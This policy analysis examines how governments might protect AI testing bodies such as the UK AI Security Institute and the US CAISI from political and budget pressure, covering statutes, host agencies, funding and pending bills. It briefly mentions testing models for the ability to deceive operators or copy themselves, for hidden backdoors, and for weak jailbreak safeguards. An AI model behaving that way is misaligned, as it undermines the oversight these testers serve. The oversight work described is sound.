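# How governments can protect AI testing bodies from budget and political swings

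## Government AI testing bodies and the ways politics reaches them

Government AI testing bodies are small public organisations that examine the most advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards, often before their developers release them. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department. CAISI was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. Both bodies date from November 2023. Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have since set up similar bodies, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

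Most government AI testing bodies depend on current ministers, budgets and host departments. Governments have long had ways to shield public bodies from this dependence, such as founding statutes, fixed terms for leaders, funding that lasts longer than a year, and legal duties to publish. Which of these would help an AI testing body depends on the work its testers do and whose cooperation they need.

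### What the testers do

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding paper, named four things to test. First, testers would check whether a model could help someone commit cyber-crime, acquire a weapon or run a disinformation campaign. The paper calls these capabilities "dual-use" because the same skill in chemistry can serve a researcher or a poisoner. Second, they would study effects on society, such as bias and psychological harm. Third, they would attack a model's safeguards to see how easily a determined user could get past them. Fourth, they would look for abilities that could lead people to lose control of a model, such as deceiving its operators, copying itself without help, or adapting when humans try to intervene.

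The American remit is narrower. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The centre's web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, emphasizes "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". CAISI also examines foreign models, partly for hidden backdoors. One of its assessments covers GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.

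A typical test before release starts with the developer giving the testers access to the model. Developers frequently supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Otherwise, a model might refuse to discuss nerve agents, and the testers would learn how well it refuses but little about what it knows. Specialists from other agencies can join in, and some of the work can take place in classified settings. The testers then send feedback to the developer, who may or may not change the product. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

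AI developers test their own models, but in 2023 the UK government gave two reasons for the state to test them too. Outsiders had no way to verify the companies' results, and only governments hold the sensitive knowledge that national security tests require. UK AISI is not a regulator, does not certify any model as safe, and takes no responsibility for release decisions. Because it cannot stop a release, it can influence people only by telling them what it found, so its freedom to report matters a great deal.

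### Voluntary agreements

Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that UK AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. Like CAISI, it relies on voluntary agreements with developers.

In May 2026 CAISI signed new agreements of this kind with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST added that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan, so politics can affect the terms of access as well as the body itself. A month later President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA, in consultation with the commerce secretary, to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to certain powerful models for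 up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order states that this section does not authorize mandatory licensing, and it does not mention CAISI. By October, however, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described the centre as playing a role in the administration's framework for testing models before deployment.

In September 2026, British testers found that a voluntary agreement did not guarantee them access to new AI models. Politico reported, from two anonymous sources, that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. ANI's *Build machines that serve us* recounts that report and a letter in which the institute confirmed that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Ministers never confirmed that the institute had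 lost access more widely. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that it was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, Narayan was asked about access to frontier systems and said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", though he was confident that the testing would go ahead.

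If Politico's sources were right, a foreign government applied the pressure through private companies. Establishing the institute by statute would probably not have stopped it unless Parliament had also given the institute the power to demand models. Even that power would be hard to enforce against a developer based in California.

### A short chronology

In November 2023 the UK government turned its Frontier AI Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. It presented the plan to Parliament as a command paper, a government document that needs no vote. In the same month the Biden administration announced a US AI Safety Institute inside NIST, days after Biden's executive order on AI. According to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026), the 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal that order. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office,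 in January 2025, and the institute kept its original name for a few more months.

The British renaming came first. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which hosted the institute at the time, quoted his assurance that its work "won't change" in the press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. Ten days later, in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, though bias had been on the founding list. He also wrote that he had instructed it to take a leading role in testing models from any source, open or closed, and had launched a new team there to study criminal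 misuse. Kyle made these choices as minister and then informed Parliament.

US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made a similar change in June 2025. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become CAISI and complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". The unit stayed inside NIST.

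The autumn 2026 renaming had little to do with testing. Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", so CAISI's acronym gained an S. The centre's published duties are almost word for word the same as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The order applies to "non-statutory documents", according to Business Today's *AI is like fake news*, and Trump asked his science adviser for draft legislation to change the definition in existing law. An agency named in an act of Congress would presumably have kept its name until Congress voted to change it.

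CAISI had no such protection. Neither Congress nor the UK Parliament passed a law creating its country's testing body, and the executive in each country decides the body's name, its remit and whether it continues to exist.

### Five points of exposure

Politics can reach a body of this kind in five places.

1. Its existence. What one minister sets up by announcement, another can remake or close by announcement. Lutnick needed only a press statement to replace the US AI Safety Institute with CAISI.
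2. Its host. A larger organisation employs the staff and holds the budget, so a reorganisation there moves the testers too. When Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 he dissolved DSIT, and UK AISI went to the Cabinet Office, as Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* describes.
3. Its leaders. A director who can lose the job at any moment has reason to avoid annoying whoever can take it away. In April 2026 a new CAISI director lasted only days before being fired, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).
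4. Its money. Testers need salaries and computing power, and somebody else decides each year how much of either they get. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget by ABC News' reckoning.
5. Its right to publish. A government can leave a body's staff and budget alone and still keep its findings in a drawer. CAISI stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why.

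A remedy for one kind of political pressure may do nothing for another. For example, a statute can guarantee that a testing body exists without guaranteeing it any funding, and a director with a secure term can still lack permission to publish.

### Authorization and appropriation

In the United States, a testing body can exist without funding because Congress normally funds federal work in two steps. An authorization is a law that permits a programme and may cap its spending, but provides no money. An appropriation is a law that provides the money, usually for one fiscal year (1 October to 30 September).

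If Congress authorized a testing body at $50 million a year but appropriated only $10 million, the body would have $10 million to spend. If Congress appropriated nothing, the body would exist in law but have no money. The opposite can also happen. CAISI has had money without an authorization of its own, so no standing law sets out its purpose or roughly what it should cost.

A president cannot fill the funding gap by executive order. Executive Order 14409 contains the usual clause making everything in it "subject to the availability of appropriations". Control of appropriations also changes with elections. Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so from January 2027 a different party will control the bills that pay for CAISI.

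In Britain the government proposes spending and Parliament, where the government usually has a majority, approves it, so UK AISI's funding follows the priorities of whoever is in office. The government currently supports the institute, and ministers promised it a further £120 million in October 2026, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

### Testing capacity and candour

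A testing body's testing capacity and candour are both worth protecting. Testing capacity is the staff, money, computing power and model access it needs to run evaluations. Candour is its ability to report findings that its government or the tested companies dislike.

A testing body can keep its ability to test models but lose its ability to report publicly, or the reverse. In 2026 CAISI signed up three more developers while its public reports stopped. Its capacity had shrunk, since staff had left and the post of director was vacant, but outsiders lost access to its results well before the centre lost the means to produce any. UK AISI had the opposite problem that September, at least for one model. It could state publicly that nobody outside the United States had Mythos 5.1, but it could not test the model.

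Capacity and candour can conflict because the people who supply a testing body's capacity are often the people its candid findings would embarrass. A developer that dislikes a published finding can be slower to share its next model, and no law in either country obliges it to share at all. A minister who dislikes one can hold it against the body when setting its budget. There is no public evidence that a developer has punished either body in this way, and the one reported case of a developer withholding access began with a request from the White House. Even so, testers may write more cautiously because they know retaliation is possible.

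Testing bodies have to promise secrecy in any case, because developers will not hand over an unreleased model without it. Executive Order 14409 provides for nondisclosure requirements in its voluntary framework. UK AISI is the best-funded agency of its kind, with more than 100 technical staff, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. Strict non-disclosure agreements also bind these staff, who discuss their worries about new systems only in private.

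The current argument over CAISI involves the same trade-off. Its officials began reporting informally to a White House office in autumn 2026, two former officials told the Associated Press for the ABC News story. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others expect that being closer to the president will bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both predictions could come true, because the centre could gain capacity while becoming less candid.

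Lost capacity is also much easier to notice than a finding that officials soften or shelve, which may leave no public trace. A budget cut appears in public accounts, a vacant director's post makes the news, and a developer may confirm that it has not shared a model. Congress could ask about CAISI's missing reports only because the centre had published earlier ones.

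## Created by the executive or by statute

Because no law established UK AISI or CAISI, the executive can rename, redirect, move or close either of them. Since 2025 it has done each of the first three to at least one of them.

The executive can rename a testing body with a press statement, as Lutnick did in 2025, or redirect one with a letter, as Kyle did the same year. Moving one can be just as informal. In October 2026 Reuters, citing The Information, reported that the White House planned to bring over three senior CAISI officials, who would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage the centre about six months earlier. None of this needed a change in the law, because no law specifies where CAISI belongs.

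A commerce secretary could close CAISI by reassigning its staff to other parts of NIST and letting its agreements with developers lapse. Congress has provided money for the centre, but Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* gives the fiscal 2026 amount as "up to" $10 million, which sets a maximum but no minimum.

### What a statute changes

Once an act sets out a body's name, purpose and location, a later government must pass another act to change them. In the United States, that takes majorities in both chambers and usually the support of 60 of the 100 senators. A British prime minister with a Commons majority can repeal a law much more easily, but still has to publish a bill and defend it in debate. South Korea's AI Basic Act already gives its institute a legal basis, and British ministers plan a statute of their own.

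Jay Obernolte, the California Republican leading the effort to write CAISI into law, argues that a statute would provide continuity. The government technology news site MeriTalk quotes him as calling it "unhealthy" for "every successive administration [to] spin up a brand-new agency". Kratsios told the same hearing that he also supported a statute, but he wanted CAISI to concentrate on technical standards. A centre that wrote standards but tested few models could satisfy Kratsios and still disappoint those who want a testing body, so how a statute words CAISI's duties matters as much as having one.

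The "Super Intelligence" order shows that a statute limits what a president can change alone. The order changed CAISI's name but left the definition of artificial intelligence in existing law as it was. *What's In A Name?* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, points out that only Congress can change that definition.

However, a statute binds the executive only as far as somebody enforces it. President Kennedy created the US Agency for International Development by executive order in 1961, and Congress established it in statute in 1998. In 2025, although Congress had not voted to abolish the agency, the Trump administration cancelled most of its programmes, dismissed most of its staff and moved what remained into the State Department.

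### H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act

Obernolte introduced H.R. 9363, the U.S. House's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), on 18 June 2026 with four co-sponsors, one of them a Democrat. The House Science Committee approved a replacement version, its *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), 29–0 the same month, with three additions that members adopted by voice vote. According to the committee's *Full Committee Markup*, the additions are standards for agentic AI (systems that act with little supervision), research into explaining how models reach their outputs, and a duty to track progress in AI that does AI research.

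The bill would give the commerce secretary 60 days to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" inside NIST, ending the secretary's freedom to move the centre elsewhere. It would not clearly forbid a repeat of autumn 2026, when officials remained NIST employees while reporting to the White House, because its text does not cover informal reporting or staff loans. The director would have a place in any White House process on AI policy and the right to send assessments directly to the National Security Council. These provisions would let the centre advise the White House without putting it under White House management.

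**Director.** The secretary would appoint a suitably experienced director within three months. The bill sets no term of office and does not restrict dismissal. Its deadline covers only the first appointment, so a later vacancy could last as long as the one CAISI has now.

**Duties.** The director would have to evaluate AI systems from American developers and from developers in "foreign adversary" countries, examine safeguards against jailbreaks and model theft, and compare American progress with that of rivals. The director would also set up a process for developers to agree to classified or unclassified tests. These agreements would remain voluntary, so the centre, like CAISI today, could not require developers to hand over their models.

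The duties leave plenty of room to redirect the work. The bill sets no minimum number of evaluations, so a director who ran one shallow test a year could claim to have complied. It also leaves the term "covered artificial intelligence system" undefined. The director would have 180 days to publish a definition, in coordination with the science adviser, the director of national intelligence and the head of the cybersecurity agency CISA, and could revise it afterwards. A narrow definition would shrink most of the testing remit without a vote in Congress, although the director could still choose to assess other relevant systems. The director would not have to publish results.

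The clause headed "Prohibition on regulations" denies the director regulatory, rulemaking and enforcement authority only under this section, so a different law could still grant some. When a developer hands over information, a separate clause bars federal, state and local governments from using it to regulate the developer's related activity. This probably makes developers more willing to cooperate, but a regulator could not act on the information even if a test revealed a serious danger in it.

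The secretary "may" study whether to move the centre to another agency of the Commerce Department or make it an agency in its own right. The study could also recommend new powers and funding levels. If the secretary does carry it out, the congressional science and commerce committees must receive it within 30 days. But a secretary who is satisfied with the present arrangement could choose not to start, and Congress would then have to raise the question itself.

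**Reporting to Congress.** Each year the secretary would send the same committees a report on the centre's budget, goals, staffing gaps and the new AI capabilities it expects. This would make neglect easier to spot, but the secretary would also be the official most likely to be responsible for it.

The bill authorizes $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. That is twice what CAISI receives now and, according to ABC News, roughly a quarter of UK AISI's budget. Obernolte called the figure "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million a year, then withdrew it. He also withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on expert hires. Roll Call reports that he conceded nobody yet knew how much money the centre would need, and that he expected a better estimate by the time the bill reached the floor. Committee chairman Brian Babin also favoured a higher figure but worried about harming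 the bill's chances.

**End date.** The whole section terminates five years after enactment.

### Five years of law, six years of money

A sunset clause ends a law, or part of it, on a set date unless the legislature renews it. If H.R. 9363 became law on 1 January 2027, the centre would have to exist by 2 March and have a director by 1 April, and the definition of covered systems would be due on 30 June. The section would end on 1 January 2032, nine months before the end of the last authorized fiscal year, which runs from 1 October 2031 to 30 September 2032.

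Later enactment would narrow the gap, but the gap would close only if enactment came at the end of September 2027, when the first authorized year would already be over. This looks like a drafting error, and Congress could fix it by changing one number.

The type of lapse matters more than the missing months. Congress often keeps funding programmes after their authorizations expire, so an expired spending authorization need not harm a programme. Here the entire section would expire, including the centre's legal name, duties, place in NIST and special hiring power. The commerce secretary could keep the centre running, but it would again depend on the executive for its existence.

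Developers might feel the loss of confidentiality first. The bill exempts what they share from freedom-of-information requests and forbids publishing it without their consent, but it has no provision to keep those protections in force after the section expires, even for material already shared. The general exemption for trade secrets would still cover much of that material, but a company deciding in 2031 whether to hand over an unreleased model would have reason to ask whether it would stay confidential.

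The timing also matters for Obernolte's argument for continuity. A section in force from January 2027 to January 2032 would keep the centre in place through the 2029 presidential inauguration but expire a year before the 2033 one. Supporters would have to win a renewal vote in 2031, and opponents could let the section lapse just by preventing that vote.

A sunset clause forces a later Congress to reconsider the centre's duties. This is useful because AI testing is only a few years old, and a Congress writing those duties in 2026 will probably get some of them wrong. A fixed end date can also win votes from members wary of creating a permanent office. But the law could instead require a review after four years and stay in force unless Congress repealed it. Congress would still have to reconsider the centre's duties, but the centre wouldn't lose its legal basis if Congress failed to act.

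### Two other designs

The Senate has a competing bill, S. 3952, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). Two Republicans, Todd Young and Marsha Blackburn, and two Democrats, Maria Cantwell and John Hickenlooper, introduced it on 26 February. In the House, Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan released a much larger discussion draft in June, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Both would write CAISI into law, but they would give the centre different purposes.

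| | H.R. 9363 | S. 3952 | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat | Inside NIST | Inside NIST | Under the commerce secretary, with no requirement to sit in NIST |
| Main purpose | Testing AI systems and their safeguards | Helping companies and agencies develop voluntary ways to assess AI | 27 duties, from testing to licensing private auditors |
| Enforcement | None | No new authority | Refers matters from audits to the attorney general |
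| Authorized money | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | No sum for the centre | $100 million a year, 2027–2029, available until spent |
| End of the centre's section | 5 years after enactment | No end date | 3 years after enactment |

S. 3952 would give its centre the longest protection but the weakest testing remit. The section on the centre has no sunset clause, so only a new act could remove it. The centre's mission would be to help others develop "voluntary best practices", which is close to the role Kratsios described. It would assess AI systems using information that was public or that companies volunteered. It would also catalogue existing tests, convene meetings twice a year and help compile a list of high-priority occupations for AI training.

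The U.S. Senate bill puts its programme for vendors to submit models for testing in a separate section from the centre's permanent mandate. NIST's head and the energy secretary would run the tests jointly, using national laboratories and classified facilities where necessary, and the programme would end after seven years. A president could therefore comply fully with the centre's mandate while the most dangerous capabilities went untested.

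The House draft, by contrast, would make the centre something close to a supervisor. The centre would license the private organisations that audit developers, receive reports of safety incidents and pass cases to the attorney general for enforcement. The draft authorizes five times as much money as H.R. 9363 and allows the centre to charge fees. Its dates also fit together better, since a law enacted on 1 January 2027 would last until 1 January 2030, three months after the last authorized fiscal year ends. But large companies might resent the centre's duties, and the centre would face its first renewal fight after only three years.

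The draft also has the director, rather than the secretary, send Congress the annual report. This small change would let the centre report directly to its overseers, though a director whom the secretary can dismiss may not speak very freely.

### Where the bills stand in December 2026

None of these proposals has become law. H.R. 9363 has gone furthest, with committee approval but no floor vote. S. 3952 went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day it was introduced and appears not to have moved since.

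Obernolte and Trahan never introduced the Great American AI Act as a single bill, which would have had to pass through as many as eight House committees. They split it into 11 bills, as Saxena explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The provisions on safety reports and outside audits became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). H.R. 9363 would establish the centre. Like the draft Act, it would add a section 5304 to the 2020 law.

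In September Obernolte said that the pieces could be recombined in one bill for a floor vote in December. But according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), Congress returned from the elections with very little time and with the annual defence bill and Pentagon funding still unsettled. The wider package could be attached to the defence bill, since the 2020 AI law that H.R. 9363 amends passed as part of an earlier one. The alliance behind the package is weakening, however. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would override only state AI laws weaker than the federal one.

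The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then dies. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the new House and 56 in the Senate, so Democratic chairs will decide which AI bills get a hearing. H.R. 9363 has a better chance than most of returning, because every Democrat who voted on it in committee supported it. George Whitesides, whose amendment on AI research the committee adopted, also co-chairs the new bipartisan AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. The bill would still have to be introduced and voted on in committee again.

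### A law without money: the Office of Technology Assessment

CAISI would still depend on appropriations if H.R. 9363 passed, and the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) shows that a statute can give a body little protection without them.

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in the Technology Assessment Act of 1972 to give its members expert advice on science and technology. A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, governed it. The office produced around 750 studies, on subjects from acid rain to missile defence. By the mid-1990s it cost about $22 million a year, a tiny part of Congress's budget.

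Republicans won both chambers in November 1994 and promised to cut Congress's spending on itself. Critics also complained that the office's reports came too slowly to help with legislation and duplicated work available elsewhere. Its defenders pointed to the quality of its studies and its small budget. In 1995 Congress gave it only enough money for the coming year to shut down, and it closed at the end of September.

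The 1972 act is still in the US Code, so reopening the office would need only an appropriation. In 2019 House appropriators proposed $6 million to begin reopening it, but the final spending law left the money out. The statute had kept a revival possible for more than two decades, but it had not preserved the staff, the working methods or the relationships with outside experts. If an AI testing body closed, it would lose these even faster, because its tests go out of date within months and developers would have no one to share models with.

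The parallel is limited because the OTA was part of Congress, which both created it and cut off its funding. No president could redirect it. CAISI would answer to a cabinet secretary and depend on Congress for funds, so either could disable it without changing its statute.

### How long US agencies last

One closure cannot show whether statutes generally help agencies survive. The political scientist David Lewis has studied the question across the federal government.

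*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) found that 62% of the US agencies it examined, all created between 1946 and 1997, had been terminated by the end of that period. Lewis was answering an older claim that public agencies hardly ever die. Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) had found that 148 of 175 federal organisations that existed in 1923, about 85%, still existed in 1973. That comparison missed agencies created after 1923 and abolished before 1973, whereas Lewis followed agencies from their creation. Political turnover was an important cause of termination, and agencies were at greater risk when power passed to people opposed to those who had created them.

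The 62% figure covers all agencies, however they were created. The most useful evidence on the difference between executive and statutory creation comes from *Agencies by Presidential Design* (2002), by Lewis and William Howell. They analysed 425 agencies established between 1946 and 1995 and found that those created by executive action were significantly less insulated from presidential control than those created by legislation. Insulation here means features such as a location outside the cabinet departments, a board instead of a single head, or fixed terms for leaders. In a 2004 article, Lewis found that insulated agencies last longer than others.

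These studies suggest that agencies with a statute tend to last longer, partly because Congress attaches protective features when it legislates. They do not prove that a statute by itself helps an agency survive, because Congress tends to legislate for causes that already have broad support, and that support might have sustained the agency anyway.

The studies are less informative about small units inside larger agencies. Lewis built his data from the *United States Government Manual*, the official directory of federal bodies, and a unit the size of CAISI could easily have come and gone without its own entry. If Lutnick closed the centre, NIST would continue, and a count of agencies might not record the closure. Survival is also a crude measure for a testing body, since CAISI counts as surviving today even though its director's post is vacant and it has no new public reports.

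H.R. 9363 would put the centre in statute but give it very little insulation in Lewis's sense. The centre would stay inside a cabinet department, under a single director whom the commerce secretary appoints for no fixed term. Lewis's findings on durable agencies are therefore less reassuring here than the centre's statutory basis might suggest.

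## Placement inside a host agency

H.R. 9363 would keep CAISI inside NIST for five years but allow the commerce secretary to study moving it. A testing body's location matters because its host does most of what a small group of researchers cannot do for itself, and can attach conditions to that help. CAISI, UK AISI and their Korean and Japanese counterparts all have host agencies, but the hosts have little in common.

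### What a host supplies and controls

None of the four testing bodies is a legal person, so each relies on its host to employ people, rent offices and sign contracts. NIST, for example, is a federal laboratory and can sign cooperative research agreements with companies. In 2024 it used them to form a consortium of more than 200 organisations around the US AI Safety Institute. Hosts also run the payroll, buy computing time and provide secure rooms. The UK government could turn a taskforce into an institute in November 2023 without a break in the work, because DSIT was already doing these jobs for the taskforce.

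A host also lends the testing body its reputation. A developer deciding whether to hand over an unreleased model will care who is asking, and NIST is easy to say yes to because it cannot fine anyone or block a product.

In return, the host controls four things.

- **The budget line.** Congress provides CAISI's money within NIST's, so the centre competes with laboratories that have nothing to do with AI.
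- **The reporting chain.** The host decides whom the director answers to and who sits in between.
- **Clearance.** Officials in the host approve what the testers publish and say in public. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and gave no explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.
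- **Priorities.** The host, or whoever instructs it, decides what the testers work on.

CAISI's workload shows how much it can matter who sets a testing body's priorities. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a recruitment notice from December 2025, mentions seventeen tasks given to the centre under the administration's AI Action Plan, besides those from the commerce secretary. The listed projects include tests of cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, studies of how much AI raises workers' productivity, and measurements of political bias in foreign models. Each may be worth doing, but a centre this small will run fewer weapons-related tests if it has to do them all.

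### CAISI inside NIST

NIST began in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. It keeps the country's official time, sells reference materials that laboratories use to check their instruments, and writes cybersecurity guidance that companies mostly follow by choice.

AI testing fits this tradition. Testers often have one AI model grade another's answers, and they need to know how far to trust the grades. They also need to know how much of the difference between two scores is noise. CAISI works on both questions, and on whether standard AI benchmarks measure what they are meant to. A police force or an intelligence agency could hire people to do this, but NIST already employs hundreds of measurement specialists.

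CAISI's director formally answers to the head of NIST, an under secretary whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent. The head of NIST answers to the commerce secretary, who answers to the president. The head of NIST is currently also CAISI's acting director, which removes one step from this chain. No law gives CAISI independence from NIST or the Commerce Department, although the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, called it "an independent division" of the department.

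### Whether CAISI should leave NIST

By mid-2026 some members of Congress thought that NIST was the wrong host for the testing body. Transformer, an AI news publication, described talks within the House Science Committee about moving it to another office in the Commerce Department, making it a separate agency within Commerce, or moving it to another department, such as Energy, State or War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department).

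The main argument for moving CAISI out of NIST but keeping it in the Commerce Department is that it would gain rank. When the administration restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, Commerce formally made the decision, and CAISI appears to have tested one of the models only days earlier. Yet Transformer found that the tests had little effect on the outcome, which emerged from a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. An office reporting directly to the commerce secretary would at least be closer to the official who signs such orders. It might also lose some of the cooperation CAISI gets because companies see NIST as harmless, since a company could reasonably worry that its test results would go to the people who write export controls. Companies already have some reason to worry about this, because CAISI is in the same department as those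 people.

The argument for moving a testing body out of Commerce altogether is that the department's mission is to promote economic growth. A department that wants American AI companies to sell more products has a reason to dislike a report that one of those products is dangerous.

The Energy Department is the strongest alternative host. It runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons, it owns some of the world's fastest supercomputers, and many of its scientists already hold security clearances. It also has a computing agreement with AI companies. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would have put a testing programme in the Energy Department and required developers to take part or pay heavy fines.

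Moving CAISI into the Energy Department would probably increase its testing capacity but make it less candid, for two reasons. First, the department has its own stake in AI, since it wants the technology for its research and works with the companies that CAISI tests. Its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split the two jobs in 1974. Congress also voted that year to take the National Transportation Safety Board out of the Transportation Department. Second, much of the weapons laboratories' work is classified, so people outside government could read fewer findings as more testing moved there.

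None of the proposed hosts would protect the centre from political control, because the president can dismiss the secretary of energy, state or war as easily as the secretary of commerce. A move would also take staff time and might require renegotiating the agreements with developers. Transformer expected no move soon. Staying at Commerce seems to me the better choice unless Congress gives the centre more protection as part of the move.

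### The White House reporting line

In autumn 2026 the White House began to draw CAISI towards itself without formally moving it. In October Reuters relayed a report of a plan to bring three senior CAISI officials to the White House. In that report, a White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department and wanted CAISI's leaders closer to where the administration makes its AI decisions. The Associated Press gave a vaguer account of informal reporting to the White House, which did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre. Neither account describes a legal transfer, so NIST presumably still employs and pays these officials.

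White House influence over the centre predates both reports. According to Transformer, the White House was behind the removal of Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher who was briefly the centre's director in April.

CAISI's staff may now have to satisfy the head of NIST, the commerce secretary, and Kratsios and Cairncross at the White House. They may also hear from the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with other officials, who report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. No public document sets out what authority the group has over the centre.

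An informal line to the White House makes interference harder to trace. In September 2019 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), another scientific agency in the Commerce Department, issued an unsigned statement that supported Trump's claim that Hurricane Dorian had threatened Alabama and contradicted the agency's own forecasters in Birmingham. Being in the Commerce Department did not protect NOAA, but the department's inspector general had a duty to investigate and showed how pressure had passed from the White House through the commerce secretary's staff to the agency. The White House has no inspector general. If one of its advisers told a CAISI official in conversation to soften a finding, the Commerce Department's inspector general could question the official but would have no authority over the adviser.

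### The end of DSIT

Burnham broke up DSIT in July 2026, three years after Rishi Sunak created it. Science went to an enlarged business department, and digital government went to the culture department. AI strategy, the adoption of AI in the public sector and UK AISI went to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government.

The official reason had almost nothing to do with testing. In the Cabinet Office fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the government argued that technology and innovation "are not separate sectors of our economy" and belonged with the departments that could make most use of them. It wanted AI at the centre of government to speed up adoption across the civil service. The fact sheet mentions the institute once, in a sentence about delivering that change. A new AI Taskforce would set overall strategy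 and "unlock the opportunities" of AI for growth. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) named Ollie Ilott, a former head of the institute, as the taskforce's leader.

The government has not been entirely consistent about the AI Security Institute's new host. Ruth Anderson, a Cabinet Office minister, told the House of Lords that the institute would join the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, a new body that combines Downing Street with the Cabinet Office's core functions. In November, the government's page for the institute placed it in the Cabinet Office. Both descriptions may be true, since the two organisations overlap, but they leave it unclear how close the institute's managers are to the prime minister's political staff.

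Burnham needed no act of Parliament for any of this. British prime ministers decide how to divide work among departments, and ministers update the law afterwards with a statutory instrument, which is legislation they make under powers in an existing act. DSIT was also created this way. Sunak announced it in February 2023, and the instrument that dealt with its legal position, *The Secretaries of State for Energy Security and Net Zero* (2023), came into force on 3 May. Because a prime minister can create a department in a day, being inside one gives a testing body little security.

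### Objections and effects

The Institute for Government, a London think tank, called the break-up of DSIT a mistake. Dunlop, in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, argued that the department had only just recovered from the disruption of being set up, and that restructuring can cost hundreds of millions of pounds, including lost productivity. She also objected to the new division of labour, in which the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, works across two departments and neither hosts the Government Digital Service, the unit that builds the state's online services.

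Ian Hogarth, who chairs UK AISI, warned that civil servants leave when they face random reorganisations, according to the business magazine Raconteur. UK AISI competes for researchers with companies that can pay them far more, so even a few resignations could end a line of testing. Hogarth's warning also shows that the institute's chair felt able to criticise a new prime minister's decision.

Others worried about delay. Lionel Tarassenko, an independent peer, told the Lords that such a reorganisation would take 12 months, which he counted as about three generations of frontier models, and asked for an assurance that the institute would keep its momentum. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* reports that Anderson replied by pointing to Narayan's seat at cabinet meetings. Two weeks after the announcement, MPs on the Commons science committee were still asking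 where DSIT's teams would end up, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* (2026).

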